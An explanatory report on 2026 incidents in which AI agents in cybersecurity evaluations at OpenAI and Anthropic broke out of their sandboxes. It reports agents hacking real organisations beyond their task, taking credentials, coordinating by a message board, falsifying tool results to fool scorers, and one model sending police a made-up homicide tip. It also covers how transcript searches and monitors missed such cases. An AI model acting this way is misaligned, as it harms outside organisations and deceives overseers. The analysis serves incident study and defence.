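These are only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) puts the full number in the tens of thousands. Hugging Face worked from the agents' own logs on a code sandbox, which would explain why the record begins two days before the agents got into its servers.

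From all this, Hugging Face could tell what the intruder had done but not who had sent it. Its disclosure called the intruder an autonomous agent system and said the model behind it was unknown. Hugging Face considered both an open-weight model and a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, but didn't mention the possibility that a company was running a test.

OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual requests involving its package server. Agents in later runs were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and some had regained administrator access with keys left over from the earlier activity. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys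 and other secrets from one of OpenAI's storage services.

On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face, which already knew an intruder had taken two of those credentials and had replaced them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. These matches are much stronger evidence of a connection than similar methods would have been, because each company had collected its records without knowing about the other's.

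OpenAI found the intrusion partly by luck. The agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems set off the July 19 alert, but that activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without it, OpenAI might have learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face traced the server name.

### Corrections to the first accounts

The July 21 statement said that GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" were responsible, which implied that OpenAI was about to sell the second model. A week later, OpenAI explained that this model was an internal prototype never intended for release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

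OpenAI also said in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August report shows that the team had received an alert about different activity and made the connection a day later. The July statement didn't mention the message board, the forbidden internet access in May or the June alert. A reader in July would have thought that the agents had broken out once, during a single evaluation.

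The outside investigators also had to correct their own work. METR first received about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR tried to trace a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, it could find only a minority of those agents. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the set contained about 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then searched for any agent that had used the board and supplied a larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

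With the larger set, METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action behind them and identified the likely agent for another six. It also found that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, which it had missed before. A set chosen by searching for known signs of an attack tends to leave out what the searchers don't yet know about.

### Why the agents went out of bounds

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a combination of unsolvable tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The evidence that unsolvable tasks contributed is strong. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

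The number of truly impossible tasks is less certain. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks, or at least 269, can't be solved using the intended flaw. Either that estimate is too high or models have passed some of these tasks by a route the developers didn't intend.

Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI allowed them to work for longer. Hard tasks produce long runs, but OpenAI set the limits, so task difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. If a persistent agent has an impossible task and plenty of time left, it can do little except look for another way to pass.

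The research model had already learned in training that such searches can earn rewards. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it, and was rewarded. Another agent had to publish a post with a specified update time on a mock social media site that offered no way to set the time. It discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to change the time, and was also rewarded.

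When OpenAI later searched the reasoning text from one of the model's training runs, it found that this kind of probing had increased during the run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI trained the model partly while the message board and the forbidden route to the internet existed, and those conditions may have helped teach it what it did in July. Missing the warnings therefore delayed the response and may also have contributed to the behaviour itself.

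The agents generally knew that they were going beyond their task. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." METR examined 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that more than 90 percent joined in. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan obeyed. Of about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six in which an agent considered telling a human, and none did.

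The incident counts as overreach because no outsider had corrupted these agents. But the messages on the board resembled prompt injections. A few agents assigned work to hundreds of others. Some messages persuaded agents to risk their own tasks in experiments that might help the group, and one of those agents reasoned, "We should obey collective." METR notes that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they accepted such orders. However, METR had agreed not to investigate the causes in training.

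### Where the explanations differ

OpenAI and METR disagree about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI said that they were trying to obtain the test solutions, and its August report still describes agents trying to cheat by finding answers online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn about the workings of the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed.

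According to METR's account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents worked out within four hours how ExploitGym generates its flags. They could then produce the right flag for any task and no longer needed stolen answers. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended flaw, so they spent days trying to get around that check. OpenAI's account doesn't include this explanation.

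As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check. If that's right, the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face, largely to learn how to fool the check, could have passed by simply submitting their flags.

METR studied motives by having an AI model classify the reasoning in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model judged that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap because an old transcript might show both a solution and how the scorer treated it. The figures support METR's emphasis on the scorer, but they also show that many agents would have taken answers if they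 had found them.

The two accounts also conflict about the transcripts. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to falsify tool results affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found false tool results recorded in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of its set. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different records from the ones METR received, but neither organisation says so.

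The false results METR found were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set them up were visible in the transcripts. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and rarely reasoned about deceiving people, although one gave its malicious change at Hugging Face a harmless description. The tests still show that an operator can't assume a transcript is accurate just because the harness recorded it. A more careful agent might have falsified results without METR noticing.

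The July attack was unusual in scale, but agents had already shown most of the behaviour behind it. According to OpenAI's own chronology, they reached the internet through the package server in May, took over the server in June, and found a new way to exchange messages soon after the rebuild. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. This history makes it hard to accept OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier that resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

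Security practitioners tend to see less novelty in the incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the intruder's moves were familiar and only its speed and autonomy were new. The remedies are therefore familiar too, such as least privilege and short-lived credentials. The central role of exposed credentials supports this view. But the agents also found flaws that nobody had known about, so fixing known flaws would not have been enough to keep defenders safe. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that the release notes for the repaired package server credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities, some of which its models found during the later review.

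Another critic, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, faulted OpenAI for restricting the outside investigators' access while taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes.

METR took no payment, but it reports that OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover, could remove non-public information from their report, and allowed only thirty verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing OpenAI removed was important to its conclusions. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redactions.

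The agreed scope is a bigger problem than the redactions because it excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response and the causes of the behaviour in training. Only OpenAI has examined why its staff let the evaluation continue on June 27, and it says little about their reasons.

### What the surviving records can settle

The order of events is well established. OpenAI and Hugging Face kept separate logs that match on particular credentials and accounts. METR used clock readings in the transcripts to estimate when each agent acted, and the median error was about 12 seconds when it tested the method on known times. The missed warnings are just as well documented, because the alerts and the responders' findings date from before the intrusion.

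The account of the agents' reasoning is less certain. The transcripts were so long that METR had to rely on other AI agents to read most of them. These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. They made errors that METR did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR found no sign that the readers had lied but could not rule it out. One of the investigators, in remarks reproduced by The Code, expects such investigations to become harder.

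The records also don't show how often agents behave this way. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents after the restart, no more than 6 percent of them used the main message board, but METR could not publish the exact number. The rate would also depend on how many agents had impossible tasks, how long they could run and whether they found the board. Almost all the agents that had been on the board for a few hours joined the attack. Neither rate would apply to an ordinary company's agents, which work on different tasks and usually have their safeguards switched on.

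OpenAI has searched millions of past runs for similar behaviour. In late July, with the review still under way, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. But people who design such a search know what happened this time and could miss an incident that looked different.

It's also impossible to know what would have happened if OpenAI had acted differently. Stopping the evaluation on June 27 would have ended the activity behind that day's alert, but it would not have changed what the research model had already learned in training. A later evaluation with the same impossible tasks and a similar package server might have ended the same way. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach, and the staff who investigated it let the agents continue.

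## Searches of past records: what Anthropic found in its transcripts

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 led Anthropic to check whether its own agents had done anything similar without anyone noticing. Anthropic had kept transcripts of its past evaluations, so it could search them. A search like this can find an intrusion that raised no alarm at the time, but only if someone kept the record and the search includes it.

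### The July search and the transcripts it missed

According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began a review on July 23 to find runs in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed off. It found signs of this on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, in which agents had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

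The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents involved six of those runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic used AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across a set that the July search had missed. The agents in these runs also had internet access. Anthropic scanned the set and found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

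Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, as it reported on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). These included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, as well as training runs and the logs of agents that other agents had started. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

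### The four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic test its models. The agent had to break into a machine to retrieve a flag, as in OpenAI's ExploitGym. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and neither company knew. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope. Each agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours, without the classifiers that normally block hacking.

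| Model | What led it outside the exercise | What it reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | An outside organisation's machine, further credentials and one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It couldn't find the flag on its target | A real company's user database | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
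| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned an attack that used a public software registry | 15 outside systems and a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The test environment shut down its target after 24 hours | An outside company's system | It recognised that the company was real and stopped |

Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company with nearly the same name as a real one. After failing to find the flag, it searched more widely, found the real company's website and broke in. Across the four runs, the agent took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considered the most serious impact of the three incidents it knew about in July. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the agent also deleted a user's account. The agent noticed accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" in the company's database, and Anthropic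 suspects that other AI agents had left them there.

Mythos 5 found setup instructions for the fictional company's developers that listed a Python package to install. The package did not exist on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it. It needed an email address to register on PyPI, and it looked for a phone number so that it could get an address. It tried to use credentials for payment services and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

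PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed and run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. Anthropic did not learn that its agent was responsible until it searched its own transcripts.

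The early Opus 4.6 model issued a command to give up when it found that it could no longer reach its target. A fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working, and the model tried seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it found a password in a file on an outside machine, gained administrator access and changed the machine's settings to make it easier to enter.

By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations then known to be affected, and neither had noticed the activity. It has since notified everyone affected by the four incidents.

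### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged that the three incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. It believed the models had tried to do what it wanted but were mistaken about where they were. Their prompt stated that they had no internet access, and in their chains of thought they often described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic also saw a hopeful pattern, because its oldest model had continued after recognising that a system was real, while its newest had stopped.

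The July account already contained a reason for doubt. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. One reason was that it did not recognise the issuers of the websites' security certificates, although the certificates were genuine. Another was that the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

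In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now attributed the incidents to both the open connection and two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

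To test for bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model had treated 72 percent as part of a simulation, clearly identified only about 1 percent as real, and not considered the question for the other 27 percent. Some of the difference arose because the copies were asked the question directly, but the original model usually reached the opposite conclusion rather than just overlooking the evidence.

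Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 percent of answers. The figure fell to about 15 percent by the 250th action and was near zero when the model published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. The model acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time when Anthropic described its answer as a private note that no operator would read, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

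### Replaying the runs with different evidence

If Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated, then evidence that they were real should have made it less likely to attack. Anthropic tested this by resampling, which means running a model again from some point in an old transcript:

1. Cut the transcript shortly before an important decision.
2. Change something the model has read, for example by adding details of a real security certificate to a tool result.
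3. Let the model continue many times from that point. If it continues for several steps, another Claude model makes up the tool results.
4. Have an AI model judge whether each continuation includes the harmful action, and compare the rate with that for the unedited transcript.

Like the paired runs that test for noninterference, this changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed.

The main experiment started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. In about 11 percent of continuations from the original transcript, the model wrote that its target might be real. Stronger evidence that the system was real raised this to 88 percent, but the model still acted outside the sandbox in about 45 percent of continuations, about the same rate as before. In one continuation, it wrote that the registry looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding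 regardless".

When Anthropic added a line stating that the server was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22 percent of continuations, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. Its beliefs therefore affected its actions, but a substantial chance of harming real people was not enough to stop it. This makes recklessness easier to establish than biased reasoning, because an agent that carries on when it thinks its target may be real is reckless even if it sincerely doubts that the target is real.

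Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read before its next step, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. This is discouraging for operators who rely on written instructions, since an instruction at the start of a run may be thousands of steps old by the time it matters.

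Resampling also showed that the internal research model, which had looked good in July because it stopped on its own, usually kept going. Anthropic replayed its run from the point where it recognised a real company and let it take up to ten more actions. It stopped within those ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the replays. If every stretch of ten actions had the same, independent chance of ending in a stop, the model would need about 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were closely related, it might never stop. Anthropic could not tell from the original transcript that stopping was a rare outcome.

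This model was much more willing to stop when it had an acceptable way to do so. In another experiment, Anthropic gave it a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised no penalty for using it. Every time, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Together with the early Opus 4.6 model's eight attempts to quit, this suggests that a working exit could have prevented some of the harm. OpenAI's agents had also gone out of bounds mostly on tasks that no model had solved.

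Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated it as a participant the organisers had arranged. Evidence that the business had existed for years made little difference to how often the model continued. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access reduced the share of continuations in which the model engaged with the site from about 69 percent to 23 percent, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. A firm instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero.

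These experiments cannot fully recreate the original runs. The edited transcripts still contain everything the model had done earlier, which may make it more likely to continue, and AI models graded most of the results. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activations and found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but the tools for this can produce false explanations.

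Anthropic did not find a single cause in training, but it regrets leaving out of the final version of Mythos 5 a set of training tasks it had developed. These tasks were impossible to complete honestly and rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic left them out partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy and partly because its employees found the version without them more usable. It now thinks that removing them probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

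These findings come from Anthropic's analysis of its own models. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can examine it, and it signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is not a substitute for that investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes say they relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

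### Why a rare event produces millions of flags

The wider search flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent. That sounds selective, but almost none of the flagged transcripts contained a serious incident. Two measures describe how well a search like this works:

precision = flagged records that contain a real case ÷ all flagged records

recall = flagged records that contain a real case ÷ all records that contain a real case

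A search needs high precision to avoid wasting reviewers' time and high recall to avoid missing cases. Flagging every record would give perfect recall but leave reviewers with the whole collection to read.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all records that contain a real case. The four incidents involved seven runs. If each run corresponds to one transcript, the known base rate is 7 in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million. The first stage's precision for serious incidents was then about 7 in 9.2 million, or 1 in 1.3 million. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, and a harmless transcript can easily contain a web address, so this low precision doesn't mean that the stage was faulty.

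The same classifier would be far more precise where incidents are common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its intended scope in 9 of 43 runs in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access. If a classifier caught every bad run and wrongly flagged 1.9 percent of harmless ones, it would raise nine correct alarms and, on average, fewer than one false alarm on those 43 runs, so its precision would be above 90 percent. On 481 million transcripts with seven bad runs, it would raise more than nine million false alarms.

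Anthropic needed an AI model for the second stage because a person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would need about 77 years of full-time work, and a minute is very little for a run that may have lasted a day. The result therefore depends on how well Claude judges other Claude models, and Mythos 5's reasoning misled at least one of Anthropic's monitors into treating the model's targets as simulated.

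### Why nobody knows how much the search missed

Anthropic gives no figure for recall. To calculate one, it would need to know how many serious incidents the 481 million transcripts contain, which is what the search was meant to find out.

The wider search found all four known incidents again, but four is a small number. Even if they were a random sample of all the incidents in the collection, a search that caught only 47 percent of incidents would find all four about one time in 20. They also aren't a random sample, because Anthropic knew about them from earlier searches, so they may be easier to find than others. All four happened in exercises by the same partner, and the people who designed the wider search already knew what these incidents looked like.

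Reviewers could rule out a common problem by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the first stage did not flag, but they would learn little about a problem that occurs a few times in millions of runs. If they read 10,000 of these transcripts and found nothing, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 contained an incident. About 472 million transcripts were not flagged, so that limit would still allow for more than 140,000 incidents.

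Anthropic could instead hide invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. As with planted backdoors, this would measure recall only for the kinds of incident that somebody thought to invent. Both methods would be useful, but neither would show how many unfamiliar incidents remain.

A search can also have poor recall because it leaves out relevant transcripts, a problem that a more accurate classifier would not fix. The July search missed the January incident for this reason. Of the four incidents now known, the other three were in the records it searched, and it found them all.

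If a classifier reads a record and misses the incident, its developers can give it better instructions or examples. If the search omits the record, the operator instead needs a complete list of where its agents have run and which networks they could reach. People are likely to leave a system off that list if they believe it has no internet connection, which is also why they leave it unguarded.

Searchers can check that belief against network logs. Even one successful connection to an outside address shows that a supposedly sealed environment is not sealed, whatever the agent wrote about it. Searchers then do not need to judge the agent's intentions, and false alarms should be much rarer. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly and checked every route to the internet before the evaluations began.

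Another of Anthropic's searches shows why it matters which environments a search covers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, describes a review of the company's recent internal evaluations. The review found no case in which a model had broken out of Anthropic's own sandbox software to reach off-limits outside resources. Models had used some misconfigurations, but without compromising any outside system. This is good news about that software, but the four serious incidents had all occurred in environments that Irregular built.

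### Lesser actions and a false police tip

The September report said only that the wider search had found nothing else as severe. On October 9, Anthropic described a number of lesser cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It divided them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
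- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some cases involved websites of US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world effects, but outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic withheld most organisations' names to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

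The best-documented case involves a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that had a form for sending tips to the police. It wrote that it remembered seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Anthropic pointed out that the page did not describe a suspect.

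Anthropic's instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not tell it to avoid forms, according to the passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A list of forbidden actions, like a fixed list of sensitive folders, protects only against what its author thought of, but inventing a witness statement in a murder case is obviously wrong even without a rule against it.

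The police said the tip had been marked as spam and nobody had passed it on for investigation. Anthropic told them about it on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the model submitted it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

This kind of action is hard to find by searching for signs of internet access. Haiku 4.5 was supposed to visit websites, so a web address in its transcript would not have looked unusual. A reviewer would have had to notice that one form among many was a police form and that the model had made up what it entered. The September statement doesn't reveal whether the wider search missed the tip, found it and judged it less serious, or never included that transcript.

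Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The company says access will stay off until it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

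## Reports from organisations whose data was reached

When Anthropic searched its transcripts, it could see what its agents had read and reasoned and which systems they had entered. The organisations that owned those systems had only their own logs of accounts, network addresses and requests, in which an agent can look just like an employee or business software. Forrester's *An AI security facepalm* recommends that security teams record an agent's model, prompt, goal, tools and intermediate decisions, because investigators otherwise have to reconstruct its intent from traces in the infrastructure. The owner of a database entered by another company's agent can't follow that advice, because the prompt and goal are on that company's computers.

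### India: access that only the AI companies noticed

On October 15, 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, published a critical-severity warning titled "AI Agents as Attack Vectors" in its *Advisories*. According to the warning, several AI providers had voluntarily told the agency that their models had reached live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation on the internet. The models had exceeded what their tasks authorised and had read business records, including personal data and confidential material.

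The agents used credentials and connection settings that people had left in application configuration and public code repositories. They also benefited from overly broad permissions in cloud service roles, which are sets of access rights that programs can use. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) adds that some of the exposed keys were in the histories of public repositories. A developer who deletes a password from the current version of a file often leaves it in earlier versions, where anyone can still read it.

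None of the affected organisations detected the access. In every case, CERT-In learned of it because a provider reviewed its own records and reported it. The agency also says that agents found and used the same exposed credential in separate operations. An organisation with an exposed credential should therefore expect it to be used more than once, and cleaning up after the first incident will not help much if the credential still works.

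CERT-In distinguishes these incidents from a criminal campaign that it found through its own investigations. The attackers in that campaign used freely available AI hacking tools for financial gain, and the time between breaking in and doing the final damage fell from days to a few hours. Some victims fixed only part of the problem and were attacked again within days, on a larger scale. The agency says the underlying weaknesses were conventional in all the recent agent incidents it observed, whether or not anyone meant harm.

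This is the clearest official evidence that agents can read confidential data without the owner noticing, but CERT-In's description of the incidents omits the names of the providers and organisations and the number of records the agents read. Its account of what the agents did also starts from what the providers chose to disclose. A provider that had kept no transcripts, or had never searched them, would have had nothing to report.

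### WorkOS: an escaped test agent that looked like an attack

WorkOS sells login and user-management software to other companies. On October 30, 2026, an employee noticed unusually heavy use of one of the company's business systems. WorkOS traced the queries to an internal tool that its sales and customer teams use to look up accounts. Someone had already finished copying records in bulk through the tool.

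WorkOS's first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, appeared on November 2. It reported that the intruder had used an AI-assisted hacking framework, and it discussed the incident alongside the growing use of agents in real attacks. Four days later, *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* gave a different explanation: a security researcher had been running cybersecurity benchmarks with a framework called ARTEX when the agent escaped its isolated test environment. The researcher had never meant the agent to contact WorkOS, and got in touch with the company after reading the first bulletin.

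By then WorkOS had also established that the first confirmed access was on October 25, five days before anyone noticed. The agent had reached names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles, customers' account histories, and information about how they used WorkOS products. It had also reached summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. The company found no effect on data outside its sales and support systems, and an outside forensics firm agreed.

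WorkOS named four gaps in the tool's protection:

1. Anyone on the internet could send requests to the tool's API, the interface through which other programs use it.
2. The API accepted a weak, predictable credential that was meant only for developers working on their own computers.
3. Nothing limited how quickly a user could make requests.
4. The company's monitoring did not detect the activity soon enough.

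WorkOS says controls in these four places would have mitigated or prevented the incident. Closing either of the first two gaps would have blocked the route the agent took, whereas a rate limit would only have slowed the copying and better monitoring would only have ended it sooner. The company had already moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger basic controls, but this tool was still on the old one. The transcripts that Anthropic's July search missed were likewise in a part that a general improvement had not yet covered.

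The researcher gave WorkOS request details, timestamps and leftover files from the activity. WorkOS and the forensics firm compared these with the company's logs and concluded that the claim was genuine. The match is good evidence of whose agent it was, since an outsider would struggle to invent matching request details. It is weaker evidence that the escape was an accident, because the target's logs would look the same either way. WorkOS writes that the researcher "confirmed" deleting all the data and sharing none of it, but this rests on the researcher's word, since server logs cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere.

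WorkOS's investigators were right about the tool the intruder used, but they could not have inferred the intruder's purpose from it, because criminals and researchers use the same tools. Hugging Face had the same difficulty in July, when it reconstructed thousands of actions but did not know that they came from a test at OpenAI. In both cases, a public disclosure reached the operator or someone who could speak for it, so publishing an incident early can help identify who was responsible as well as warn customers.

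### Spain: an agent that somebody aimed

Unlike these accidents, the Spanish case was reported as an attack. On September 14, 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), announced the first breach notification it had received in which an AI agent had reportedly carried out the attack. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent first looked for weaknesses in generic files and then logged in. It searched the application for further weaknesses by itself and used those it found to change personal data and open invoices.

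The AEPD writes that a third party apparently used the agent to link the stages of the attack. As far as anyone knows, the agent was doing what its operator, the attacker, wanted, so it was neither corrupted nor overreaching.

The identity of whoever directed the agent is not public. Qué!'s *El primer ciberataque de IA en España ya está en la AEPD* (2026) reported two days later that nobody knew who had launched the attack, and that no company had been confirmed and no model identified. The AEPD calls the model well known but does not name it, and cautions that its use does not mean the model or its provider had been compromised. Markovic's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026) describes the breach as carried out by an autonomous agent, which matches the notification but could leave readers thinking that nobody had directed the agent.

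In September, the AEPD had confirmed only that an organisation had filed a notification with this content, which the regulator had not yet analysed. Its post describes the agent's steps in the past tense. It uses the conditional, which Spanish writers use for claims they have not verified, when it says that an AI agent carried out the attack and that a third party used the agent. The AEPD also declined to infer a trend from a single case. It received 518 breach notifications in June 2026 alone, and some of those might also have involved agents that the victims mistook for people or ordinary hacking scripts.

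### When the agent is the organisation's own

A company's own agent can also expose data without an attacker or outside visitor. In *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta*, Bonifield (2026) reports that an agent gave a Meta employee inaccurate technical advice, which led to Meta employees having unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. The news outlet The Information first reported the incident.

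The word "rogue" is misleading here. The agent gave a wrong answer, and an agent can do that without opening any of the data the answer exposes. A reviewer who searched its tool calls for forbidden files might find none. The people who gained access were employees with genuine accounts, so their logins would not have looked suspicious either. Wrong advice also doesn't fit the definition of overreach well, because giving advice may have been the agent's job. Companies that count only the data their agents read will miss this kind of exposure.

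During OpenAI's July incident, agents read hundreds of secrets from one of the company's storage services, a plainer example of agents overreaching against their own operator. A notice about the incident from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the conditions that make agents more likely to act unexpectedly. Both conditions are common in ordinary offices and can arise without an attacker.

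Unlike WorkOS, a company in this position can hold both the transcript and the access log and compare them. The person whose data the agent read has neither record. If the mail assistant put a colleague's sick leave into a briefing, that colleague would learn of it only if someone who had read the briefing told them.

### What alerted the victims

The cases differ a good deal in how the organisation found out.

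| Organisation | Who ran the agent | How the organisation learned of it | Time from first known access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian organisations | AI providers | The providers disclosed it | Not published |
| WorkOS | A security researcher | An employee noticed heavy use of a connected system | 5 days |
| Spanish organisation | An unidentified third party | Not published | Not published |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Its own alerting system connected several signals | About 2 days |
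| Two organisations that Anthropic's agents entered | Anthropic | Anthropic told them | Not published |

WorkOS noticed the problem because of the high volume of use. A company can detect this automatically by setting a limit on normal use, but the limit has to be well above what busy employees do. Suppose salespeople look up as many as 100 accounts on a busy day and the alarm goes off at 200. An agent that reads 150 a day will have read 4,500 after a month without triggering it. A lower limit would catch the agent but would also interrupt the salespeople every time a large customer called.

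A rate limit that slows an intruder without raising an alert gives the company more time, but it also flattens the spike in activity that an employee might have noticed. Rate limits should therefore raise an alert whenever someone reaches them.

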